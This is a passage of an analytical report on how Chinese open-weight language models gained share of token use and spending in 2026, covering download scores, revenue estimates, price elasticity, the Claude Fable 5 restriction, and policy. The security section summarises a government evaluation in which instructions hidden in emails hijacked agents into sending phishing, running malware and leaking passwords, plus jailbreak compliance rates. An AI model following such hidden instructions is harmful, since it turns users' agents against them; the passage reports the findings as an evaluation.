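| Qwen3.5-122B | China | 100–250 billion | 7.4 | 7.3 | not yet reached | not yet reached |
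| MiniMax M2.1 | China | 100–250 billion | 4.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 million |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | over 250 billion | 1.6 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 10.4 million |
| GLM-5 | China | over 250 billion | 5.9 | 20.2 | 7.4 | 8.1 million |
| GLM-4.7 | China | over 250 billion | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 million |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | China | over 250 billion | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 million |

Lambert and Brand take the high scores of gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 Super as a sign that US models are relatively popular, even long after release. The scores show that US developers can win users when they publish a strong model of a convenient size. But gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 had almost the same number of downloads after 90 days, and gpt-oss-120b scored more than twice as high because the cutoff in its class was lower, at about 475,000 against 1.1 million. In Kimi's class it would have scored about 9.4. The set of large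 recent models also includes no US model above 250 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how one would have done against GLM-5 or Kimi K2.5.

Early scores can also fail to predict later demand. DeepSeek V3.2 had about 650,000 downloads after 90 days and scored below 1 throughout, but the ATOM Report's own list shows 16 million by 23 May 2026, fourth in its class. Either demand surged after the first three months or the two counts cover different files.

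The cutoffs have risen since the spring. In September, *Artifacts Hub*, a site run by Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, gave GLM-5.3 a score of 3.39 after seven days, with 410,100 downloads. This implies a cutoff of about 121,000, about twice the 61,000 in the ATOM Report. With the older cutoff, GLM-5.3 would have scored 6.7, higher than GLM-5 in its first week.

US developers have also kept publishing smaller models. 凤凰网 reported that Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning had 2.44 million downloads by the end of November and Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B had 1.25 million. The Stochastic Parrot counted about 450 million downloads of Qwen models and their copies in September alone.

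## Estimating shares of the whole market

In late November 2026, Chinese open-weight models processed about 68% of OpenRouter's tokens, but OpenRouter handles only a small part of the world's spending on AI models. Nobody publishes complete figures for the market, so any estimate has to combine company accounts, surveys, payment records and guesses.

### How small OpenRouter is

OpenRouter charges customers a fee of about 5% on what they spend on models. *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (Asplund, for the research firm Sacra) estimated that OpenRouter's revenue was running at $140 million a year in July 2026. If all of that came from the fee, customers were spending $140 million / 0.05 = $2.8 billion a year, or $0.7 billion a quarter. Anthropic alone had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, according to the stock market filing reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs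 jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

Different assumptions change the result as follows:

| Assumption | Spending through OpenRouter, per quarter | Compared with Anthropic's $17 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $140 million a year, 5% fee | $0.70 billion | 4% |
| Average fee of 10% | $0.35 billion | 2% |
| Revenue kept growing 29% a month from July to September | $0.92 billion | 5% |
| Revenue was twice the estimate | $1.40 billion | 8% |
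| 250 trillion tokens a week at $0.14 per million | $0.46 billion | 3% |

The last row uses OpenRouter's own volume and average price for late November. Spending on OpenRouter grew over the year, so the result should be higher than the July figure, but it is lower. Either Asplund's revenue estimate is too high or OpenRouter has income besides the 5% fee. The conclusion holds in both cases, because even if the first row were six times higher, OpenRouter's customers would spend only a quarter as much as Anthropic earns.

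Anthropic's revenue also includes subscriptions. Sacra's *Anthropic* puts them at 21% of revenue for the first nine months of 2026 and usage-based sales at 79%. If the same split held in the third quarter, usage-based sales were about $13.4 billion, and OpenRouter's $0.7 billion was 5% of that.

OpenRouter's share of the market is larger when measured in tokens, but still a minority. Asplund put its volume at about 250 trillion tokens a month in June, or 8 trillion a day. Cloutier and colleagues reported in August that Fireworks, a US inference provider, was processing more than 40 trillion a day, twice what OpenAI's API processed at the end of March. Fireworks hosts open-weight models, including Kimi K3, so a lot of open-weight use is missing from OpenRouter's data too.

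### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, up from about $6.7 billion in the second, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). Anthropic's rose from $11.6 billion to $17 billion. Their combined quarterly revenue grew by about $8.7 billion, even as open-weight models came to process most of the tokens on the routers.

The two totals are not quite comparable. Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales. Consumer sales also make up a larger share of OpenAI's revenue than of Anthropic's. *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍* (东方财富网, 2026) reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said businesses and consumers each bring in about half of its revenue. A comparison limited to business customers would use about $5 billion for OpenAI.

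### What the Chinese developers earn

Z.ai and MiniMax are listed in Hong Kong and publish accounts. Moonshot is private, but people familiar with the company have told reporters what it told investors. All three have given a run rate, which is one month's revenue multiplied by 12.

| Company | Revenue, first half of 2026 | Run rate, August 2026 | Implied revenue in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | $142 million | $1.6 billion | $133 million |
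| MiniMax | $117 million | over $0.8 billion | $67 million |
| Moonshot AI | not published | over $1.0 billion | $83 million |
| **Total** | | **$3.4 billion** | **$283 million** |

The first-half figures come from The Information's *Chinese AI Model Firm Z.ai’s API Sales Surge in First Half* and 卜's *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%*. The run rates come from 虎嗅's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026), 第一财经's *上半年收入超去年全年，MiniMax创始人：下一阶段拼速度和决策* (2026) and 杨's *消息称月之暗面瞄准今年年底 20 亿美元年化收入* (2026).

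OpenAI and Anthropic together earned an average of $9 billion a month in the third quarter. The three Chinese companies' $283 million was about 3% of the five companies' total. But the Chinese companies were growing much faster. Z.ai earned nearly as much in August as in the whole first half of the year, and Moonshot's run rate more than tripled between June and August.

Run rates are less reliable than accounts, because a company can choose a good month and nobody audits the figure. Some of the revenue counted also has little to do with competition between language models. MiniMax, for example, sells a video app, Hailuo, and its consumer products brought in 37% of its first-half revenue.

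The total also leaves out DeepSeek, which publishes no accounts, and Alibaba. DeepSeek is the largest open-weight developer on OpenRouter, but its prices are so low that including it would change the total less than one might expect from its traffic. If DeepSeek sold 100 trillion tokens a day at 3 cents per million, it would earn $3 million a day, or $1.1 billion a year, which is what OpenAI earned in about ten days in the third quarter.

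### Sales through hosts and cloud platforms

The revenue in a developer's accounts can be much less than what customers spent on its open-weight model. Fireworks owes Z.ai nothing when it sells GLM-5.2, because the model has an MIT licence. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, and payments from Cursor's customers count as Cursor's revenue.

Cloud platforms add to this problem. According to 杨, Reuters reported in August that Moonshot was discussing a 30% revenue share with Microsoft, Amazon and Google. If Moonshot received 30%, $100 spent on Kimi through Amazon would add $30 to its revenue, while $100 spent on Claude through Amazon adds $100 to Anthropic's. Comparing the two companies' revenue would then understate cloud spending on Kimi by a factor of more than three.

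Cloud providers know which models their customers use, but their published revenue combines models with storage, computing and other services. When a company rents chips from a cloud provider to run DeepSeek itself, the provider reports that revenue only as computing.

### Surveys and payment records

Surveys can reach customers that routers miss, such as a bank that buys Claude under a contract with Amazon. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm whose surveys of companies' model use are often quoted, is an investor in Anthropic, so it gains if Anthropic looks strong. That doesn't make its results wrong, but it is a reason to check who answered the surveys and what they were asked.

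Surveys have trouble measuring shares of spending because a few customers account for much of it. According to Sacra, five customers accounted for about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and about 11,900 of some 40 million customers accounted for 74% over 12 months. A survey of several hundred companies could miss all five of the largest. Many surveys instead ask which models a company uses, which measures the share of companies using each model rather than its share of spending. If 100 companies each spend $1 million a year on Claude and half of them also spend $10,000 on DeepSeek, DeepSeek has 50% of the companies and 0.5% of the spending. Respondents may also not know that a product their company bought runs on a Chinese model.

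Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, has records of what its customers paid. These records avoid errors of memory, but they show the seller, not the model. A payment to Anthropic is for a closed-weight model, while a payment to Amazon or OpenRouter could be for either kind. Ramp's customers are also not a random sample of businesses, and few are likely to be in China. Such data is best for tracking whether companies start or stop paying OpenAI and Anthropic, but is weak evidence about open-weight use.

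### Self-hosted models

A company that runs a downloaded open-weight model on its own machines pays for chips, electricity and staff but not for tokens, so its spending never appears as model revenue. For example, the 906 million GLM tokens that Pegatron's developer used would not appear in Z.ai's accounts.

Z.ai's revenue from installations on customers' own machines fell from 148 million to 67 million yuan between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while its API and platform revenue rose from 29 million to 825 million, according to 李, in *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%*. This shows that Z.ai's paying customers moved towards the cloud, but it is weak evidence about self-hosting in general, since companies can download the same models for free.

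The effect of self-hosting on market share depends on how many tokens companies process this way and how one values them. Suppose self-hosted use outside China were as large as Fireworks' volume, 40 trillion tokens a day. Its value per quarter would be:

| Price applied to each million tokens | Value per quarter |
|---|---|
| $0.05, roughly OpenRouter's average for open-weight models | $0.2 billion |
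| $0.41, GLM-5.3's list price for an agent | $1.5 billion |
| $3.81, Pegatron's cost on a shared machine | $14 billion |

The last figure, which would put Chinese models close to Anthropic in spending, is not realistic. Processing 40 trillion tokens a day at Pegatron's efficiency would take about 1.2 million Nvidia B200 chips running around the clock. Companies that process so many tokens would either run their machines much more efficiently than Pegatron, which lowers the cost, or buy from a host. Self-hosting is therefore more likely to add a few percentage points to Chinese models' share of spending than to overturn the result, though it could add more to their share of tokens.

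### A range outside China

The estimate below covers money paid to model developers and hosts outside China in the third quarter of 2026. It includes subscriptions and leaves out self-hosting. The low case combines a low estimate for Chinese open-weight models with a high estimate for their competitors, and the high case does the reverse.

| Part of the market | Low case | High case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
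| Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot, sales outside China | $0.3 billion | $0.7 billion | run rates stated by the companies; share from abroad guessed at 40% to 80% |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba and others, sales outside China | $0.1 billion | $0.4 billion | guessed |
| Chinese models on outside hosts | $0.2 billion | $1.5 billion | Fireworks' volume reported; price guessed at $0.05 to $0.41 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | $27 billion | $27 billion | reported |
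| Google and other competitors | $8 billion | $2 billion | guessed |
| **Share of Chinese open-weight models** | **about 2%** | **about 8%** | |

MiniMax, the only one of the three with a published split, earned 61% of its first-half revenue outside mainland China. The row for outside hosts counts all of Fireworks' tokens as Chinese and leaves out other hosts, two errors that at least partly cancel out. The range widens to 2–11% if only Anthropic's usage-based sales and OpenAI's business revenue are counted, which together come to about $18 billion.

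On Vercel, where customers can switch models easily, Chinese open-weight models had a larger share of spending, 14% in August. Their share of the whole market outside China could exceed 10% only if they had large sales that appear in none of these sources, or if self-hosted use were valued highly.

The range for tokens is much wider because Anthropic does not publish its volume, so it has to be estimated from revenue. Usage-based sales of $13.4 billion a quarter are about $146 million a day. That buys 89 trillion tokens a day at Fable 5.1's list price for an agent, $1.64 per million tokens, or 194 trillion at Opus 5.5's $0.75. Customers who cache more of their input would get more tokens for the same money.

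| Tokens per day outside China | Low case | High case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese open-weight models | 40 trillion | 150 trillion | Fireworks' volume as a starting point; the rest guessed |
| Anthropic | 190 trillion | 90 trillion | calculated from revenue and list prices |
| OpenAI, Google and others | 300 trillion | 60 trillion | OpenAI's API, about 20 trillion in March, reported; the rest guessed |
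| **Share of Chinese open-weight models** | **about 8%** | **50%** | |

Adding 40 trillion self-hosted tokens a day would move the range to 14–56%. OpenRouter's 68% lies outside both ranges, so it is a poor estimate of the Chinese share of all tokens. On this evidence, though, Chinese open-weight models may already process half of the tokens outside China, or less than a tenth.

### Inside China

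OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China, so US closed-weight models have only a small share there, from customers who get around the restrictions. Chinese open-weight models compete there mainly with Chinese closed-weight ones, such as ByteDance's Doubao and some of Alibaba's Qwen models.

The published accounts cover very little of this market. MiniMax earned $46 million in mainland China in the first half of 2026, and some of that came from its video app and other consumer products. Alibaba sells both open-weight and closed-weight models, and DeepSeek's sales are unknown. Large domestic companies can also run DeepSeek or Qwen on their own machines, and that use doesn't appear in revenue figures. Open-weight models could have between a quarter and three-quarters of the market, by tokens or by money, and be consistent with what is known, but that range is almost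 entirely a guess.

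## Finding out what caused the shift

Open-weight models, most of them Chinese, went from 31% of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025 to 78% in late November 2026. During that year, open-weight models stayed cheap and got much better, and agents took over most of the traffic. Developers also gave some models away for a while, and US export controls took Claude Fable 5 offline for almost three weeks. Nobody has run an experiment that separates these causes, but they predict different patterns:

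| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Lower price | The open-weight share rises when the price gap widens and falls when it narrows |
| Better performance | The share jumps when a stronger open-weight model comes out, even an expensive one |
| Growth of agents | The share rises in step with agents' part of the traffic |
| Free offers | Tokens rise without spending, and fall when the offer ends |
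| US access restrictions | The share rises when a US model disappears and falls when it returns |

### Prices were low before the shift

Low prices alone don't explain the timing. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) collected prices and token counts from OpenRouter's website and matched 152 models to their scores on Artificial Analysis' index. At the same score, open-weight models cost about 87% less than closed-weight ones. Yet the paper puts the open-weight share of traffic at 25% in December 2025, down from 45% that August. The August figure is doubtful, because the paper's introduction gives a share that was always below 30%, and OpenRouter's own logs peak at about a third. On any of these figures, open-weight models had less than half of the traffic despite their lower prices.

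Price changes in 2026 give a better test. DeepSeek's August price rise nearly doubled the off-peak cost of running an agent on V4 Flash and more than tripled the peak cost. If customers had chosen DeepSeek only for its price, many should have left. But in early September the two versions of V4 Flash together still handled more tokens on OpenRouter than any other model. On Vercel's router the open-weight share rose from 36% in July to 56% in August, while the average price per token fell by 23.2%, as Kitson reported. By October OpenAI's small Luna model cost about the same as DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, but the open-weight share on OpenRouter kept rising. The test is imperfect because even after the price rise V4 Flash cost a small fraction of what Anthropic charged for Opus.

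Buyers may also have become more sensitive to price while the price gap stayed the same. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC that US companies used to adopt AI with little thought for cost but now watch it closely, according to 许. Augusto Marietti, who runs Kong, told Axios that open-weight use had surged because flagship models were "too expensive". Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, compared using frontier models for everyday work to "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods". Neither company is neutral, since Kong sells software for connecting companies to many models and Mozilla campaigns for open source. But OpenRouter's data also show weekly spending growing more slowly than token use since early October, and OpenRouter suggests that customers have begun to manage their AI costs more urgently.

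Xu also blames US companies for raising the prices of their flagships, which is partly right. Anthropic kept the list price of Opus unchanged from late 2025 until September 2026, when it cut the price, but in June 2026 it introduced Fable at twice the price of Opus.

### Stronger models brought in spending

Kimi K3 is a useful test of whether performance contributed to the shift because it was expensive for a Chinese model. In July, running an agent with OpenRouter's mix of tokens cost almost 40 times as much on K3 as on V4 Flash. Open-weight models' share of spending on OpenRouter nonetheless rose from 15% to 29% in two weeks around K3's release. If spending on closed-weight models stayed the same, spending on open-weight models more than doubled.

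Some of that was probably curiosity about a new model, but open-weight models still had just over a quarter of spending four months later, in late November. Part of that share comes from the September price cuts at Anthropic and OpenAI, which by themselves lowered the closed-weight share of spending.

The jump also appears in Vercel's figures, where K3 and GLM-5.2 more than doubled the open-weight share of spending in July. Anthropic's share rose too, from 61% to 65%, so K3 did not gain on Vercel at Anthropic's expense, and it was the other US developers that lost share.

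DeepSeek's recovery on OpenRouter after it released V4 Flash in late April looks more like a response to price. DeepSeek also released the stronger V4 Pro that month, but the traffic came from the Flash models. Over the whole year, DeepSeek had 46% of open-weight tokens but only 31% of open-weight spending, according to 凤凰网. Caching lowered the price further, because DeepSeek supplied 99% of agents' input from its cache (Zhang). Demand for V4 Flash and K3 suggests that most customers bought the cheapest model good enough to run an agent, while a smaller group paid for quality.

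### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

*Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* points out that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 one day after the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and Anthropic suspended Fable. Companies that had lost Fable could download a rival model the next day. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis' index, against 56 for Opus 4.8, 55 for GPT-5.5 and 44 for the next-best open-weight models. It offered similar coding ability for as little as a quarter of the cost.

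Because the two events were a day apart, nobody can say how much of GLM-5.2's fast start came from its quality and how much from the restrictions. If the restrictions had been the main cause of the shift, customers should have drifted back after Fable returned on 1 July. Instead, the open-weight share of tokens on Vercel rose from 29% in June to 36% in July and 56% in August. US companies had also been sending more than 30% of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models every week since February, four months before the restrictions.

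Anthropic also did not lose its other customers. Its share among the four largest US closed-weight developers on OpenRouter reached 68% at one point in June, according to Zhang. The restrictions may have had a slower effect if companies learned from them that a government can switch off a closed-weight model, which nobody can do to a downloaded file. Monthly shares are too coarse to show such an effect.

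### Agents and free offers

Agents overtook people in token use on OpenRouter on 6 February 2026. Chinese models' share of US companies' tokens passed 30% that same week, which fits the explanation that agents caused the shift. That explanation fits the platform as a whole badly, because the open-weight share was 31% in March, the same as in December, despite the growth in agent use.

Agents sent 19% of tokens in December and 79% in November. If this growth alone explained the shift, agents and everyone else would each have used open-weight models for a fixed share of their tokens throughout. For the overall open-weight share to rise from 31% in December to 73% in the week of 9 November, that fixed share would have had to be 88% for agents and 18% for everyone else.

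Agents' spending rules that out. In early January they paid more per token than human users did, so they must have relied heavily on expensive closed-weight models. By November they paid less than a third of the human price. Agents themselves moved to open-weight models during the year. According to OpenRouter, only a few developers had models capable of long autonomous work in January and February, and open-weight models reached that level later, which let them meet the demand agents had created.

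Free offers do shift token use between models. Demirer and colleagues attribute the fall in the open-weight share in late 2025 to popular models from xAI, a US company that gave its coding model away for part of that time. Free offers cannot explain the 2026 rise, because the open-weight share of spending also grew.

### How buyers respond to price

Price elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity sold for each 1% change in price. Aubakirova and colleagues compared the price and use of models on OpenRouter in 2025 and found that models priced 10% lower were used only 0.5 to 0.7% more on average. They made no claim about cause, and their comparison can't establish one because better models cost more and also attract more customers, which hides the effect of price.

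Demirer and colleagues got around this by comparing hosts that sell the same open-weight model. The weights are identical, so a difference in quality between models cannot explain why customers prefer one host. The regression covers 32,539 observations, each the tokens that one host processed with one model on one day. It accounts for the host's speed, its delay before answering and the maximum length of text it accepts. Three versions control for progressively more:

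| Estimate | What it compares | Elasticity | Extra tokens for a 10% lower price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aubakirova and colleagues | different models, open and closed | −0.05 to −0.07 | 0.5–0.7% |
| Demirer and colleagues, dates only | different open-weight models and hosts | −0.55 | 6% |
| Demirer and colleagues, same model | hosts of one model | −1.08 | 12% |
| Demirer and colleagues, same model, host and day | price changes by one host, relative to other hosts of the model | −1.11 | 12% |

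The estimate doubles when the comparison stays within a model, which shows how much differences in quality had masked the response to price. But −1.11 measures how easily customers switch between sellers of the same model, and their willingness to switch from Claude to DeepSeek could be very different. OpenRouter's software also chooses hosts for many customers, partly by price, so some of the response comes from the router's rules.

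Even at an elasticity of −1.11, price cuts explain only a small part of the growth. DeepSeek's cheapest model cost about 4.5 times as much for an agent in early 2025 as in October 2026, and that drop would multiply use by about five. Weekly open-weight tokens on OpenRouter grew more than a hundredfold in a year. Prices would have had to fall about 70-fold to cause that much growth. Demirer and colleagues warn that companies may take much longer than a few days to respond to lower prices, so the long-run effect could be larger.

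Comparing totals from before and after exaggerates the response to price. Paid tokens on OpenRouter grew 52-fold between January and November while the average price fell 84%. Attributing all of that growth to the lower price would give an elasticity of about −2.2, twice the careful estimate. Other changes that year also contributed, including the arrival of agents and the growth of OpenRouter itself.

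In 2026 Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis published a successor with the same main title in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. It still reports that open-weight models cost about 90% less than comparable closed ones, but its abstract emphasises the rapid turnover among leading models rather than the response to price.

### Why buyers ignored cheaper models in 2025

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, asked why closed-weight models had 80% of OpenRouter's tokens and more than 95% of its revenue despite costing six times as much as open-weight models. Open-weight models had about 90% of the performance of closed-weight models and usually caught up within three to six months. Nagle and Yue looked for cases in which a customer used a closed-weight model although an open-weight one was cheaper and scored higher on benchmarks, and calculated what the customer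 would have saved by switching.

The savings on OpenRouter in 2025 came to between $104 million and $146 million, or 57–80% of spending there. Scaled up to the whole market, they come to $24.8 billion a year in the preferred estimate. This scaling is fragile because it applies the pattern on OpenRouter, which has less than 1% of the market, to a market that Menlo Ventures put at $35.1 billion based on surveys. The full range of estimates, $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion, also reflects two other ways of sizing the market.

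Nagle and Yue mention switching costs, trust in a brand and reluctance to use foreign models as possible reasons, but their data cannot separate these. Open-weight models trail by much more on private tests than on public ones, so some of the closed-weight models that looked worse on benchmarks were probably better at the customers' work. A simpler explanation for their choices is that they knew this. The calculation also uses the price of tokens rather than the cost of a finished task.

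If habit and switching costs were the main obstacle, they weakened very quickly on OpenRouter. Zhang reports that 84% of its tokens in November went to models less than three months old. But OpenRouter attracts people who like to change models, and part of that share comes from customers moving to a new version of a model they already used. On Microsoft's Azure cloud, by contrast, Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of companies used a single model in any given month, and most of those using several gave one model over 90% of their work. Azure's data end in mid-2025 and cover mostly OpenAI models, so they are little help in judging Chinese ones, but they suggest that most companies are slower to switch than OpenRouter's customers.

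### New work or customers taken from Claude

Growth in open-weight use need not mean that people stopped using Claude. Demirer and colleagues followed the five most popular models on OpenRouter for about 20 days around each of six big launches in 2025. New versions of Anthropic's Sonnet mostly took customers from older ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 succeeded without immediate losses for other models. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* reports the same conclusion from a workshop of economists, that new models rarely take users from other developers.

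All six launches were of US closed-weight models, and customers can take longer than a few weeks to switch. The result still fits what happened in 2026. Closed-weight traffic on OpenRouter grew 15-fold in the year, so most of the growth in open-weight models must have come from new work. Coding is the exception, or at least the clearest case of displacement, because Anthropic lost much of its share of programming spending on OpenRouter while Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek gained.

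### Companies that switched

The most commonly cited case is Lindy, which sells AI assistants and moved from Claude to DeepSeek in June 2026. Its chief executive gave cost as the reason. That is consistent with Lindy paying for every token its customers' assistants use, and with V4 Flash having come out about two months earlier. But Fable disappeared and GLM-5.2 came out in the same month as the move.

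Other customers have added a Chinese model without giving up the US ones. In July, Claude and ChatGPT were still the most used models on LaunchLemonade, an AI agent platform for regulated industries, but GLM-5.2 was in the top five. Its founder, Cien Solon, said that companies with more developed AI strategies were the most ready to use Chinese models, and for particular workloads. In February David Heinemeier Hansson, a well-known programmer and the founder of the software company 37signals, made Kimi K2 the model he uses every day, according to TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026). His choice attracted attention, but it is one person's preference.

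Cursor must have had a different reason. It built its Composer 2.5 coding model on Kimi K2.5, which it could not have done with Claude at any price because Anthropic doesn't release the weights. None of the five explanations in the table covers this reason. Yacine Jernite, who leads machine learning work at Hugging Face, told CNBC that companies increasingly want cheaper AI that they can control and adapt, and that this often means using a Chinese model. Hugging Face distributes open-weight models and benefits if he is right, but Cursor's choice supports his claim.

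Companies have little reason to announce that they have gone back to a more expensive supplier, so published cases probably overrepresent successful switches. Data on individual users are less selective. Aubakirova and colleagues grouped OpenRouter users by the month they first tried a model and tracked their later use. About 40% of those who took up Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still using it five months later. DeepSeek's groups were less stable. Many users left quickly, and some of them came back two or three months after they had started. Aubakirova and colleagues think these users tried the alternatives and found that DeepSeek suited them better. Price could also explain the pattern, as could projects that paused and restarted.

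### Security and censorship

In September 2025 CAISI published the most detailed official warning about Chinese models. Its researchers tested three DeepSeek models against four US ones on 19 benchmarks, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the results:

- **Hijacking.** An attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as those on frontier US models to follow them. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords.
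- **Jailbreaking.** With a common trick for getting around a model's refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.
- **Censorship.** DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the US models.

How much each finding matters depends on what the buyer uses the model for. Jailbreaking matters to a company that runs a public chatbot and much less to one whose own engineers use a coding agent. Political censorship rarely affects a bug fix. Hijacking is the serious risk for coding agents, because they routinely read web pages and other people's code. The summary gives a ratio without the underlying rates, so a buyer can't tell from it how often an attack would work.

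The announcement is also openly political. In it, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, says that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". That doesn't invalidate the tests, but they didn't simply compare open models with closed ones, because one of the four US models was the open-weight gpt-oss. The findings also describe R1 and V3.1, which DeepSeek has since replaced with V4, and at least the finding on cost is out of date. In 2025 CAISI found that a US model of similar ability cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best, but in April 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable US model on five of seven benchmarks.

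Buyers do not seem to have taken much notice of the warning. US companies' use of Chinese models on OpenRouter rose sharply about four months later. Security risks can still deter banks or defence firms that do not appear in OpenRouter's data.

### Bans, data law and US hosting

Privacy is a separate problem from the model's behaviour because it depends on who runs the model. A company that buys directly from DeepSeek sends its text to a Chinese firm, and China's 2017 intelligence law requires Chinese organisations to assist state intelligence work. European law also restricts the transfer of personal data to countries with weaker protection. Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data in January 2025, and Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices a few days later.

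Using a US or European host removes most of this difficulty, since running the weights on a server in Virginia sends no data to Hangzhou. The change of host doesn't affect the model's behaviour, so a model that was easy to hijack is still just as easy to hijack. The buyer can limit the damage by restricting what the agent may do, or can train the model further.

Many customers don't use a US host. Vercel's open-weight share counts only tokens that Chinese developers processed themselves, so more than half of the traffic on the US company's router went directly to Chinese companies in August. But concern about data is growing among customers who spend more. Accounts that require hosts to keep no copy of their data more than doubled their share of OpenRouter's spending in a year.

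Some proposals in Washington would go further than banning an app. A bill Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 proposed to ban imports of AI technology developed in China, which could have covered downloaded weights. The No Adversarial AI Act, from June 2025, proposed to keep Chinese models out of federal agencies. A general import ban would be much harder to enforce than a rule for federal agencies, which the government can easily apply through purchasing, because thousands of copies of the weights are already on American machines and many US products contain adapted versions under other names.

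### Too few chips

Chinese developers have sometimes been unable to serve all their customers, as Moonshot was after it launched K3. This limits their revenue more than it limits the use of their models, because US hosts with their own chips can serve the remaining customers once the weights are published. The developer has to handle all the demand alone only in the days between a model's launch and the publication of its weights.

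Outside hosts also run short of computing capacity. Demirer and colleagues expected faster hosts to attract more tokens, but found the opposite in their simplest regression. They attribute this to hosts' fixed capacity, which makes popular hosts slow down.

A lasting chip shortage could do more harm by changing what Chinese companies choose to publish. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) used Hugging Face data to estimate what developers gain and lose by being open. The immediate benefits covered less than half of the immediate costs, so developers must be publishing for later gains. A company that is short of chips and under pressure to earn money may decide it can't wait for those gains. Alibaba already keeps some of its Qwen models closed. If companies stopped publishing weights, buyers could keep using the models they had downloaded, but those models would fall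 further behind with every new closed-weight release.
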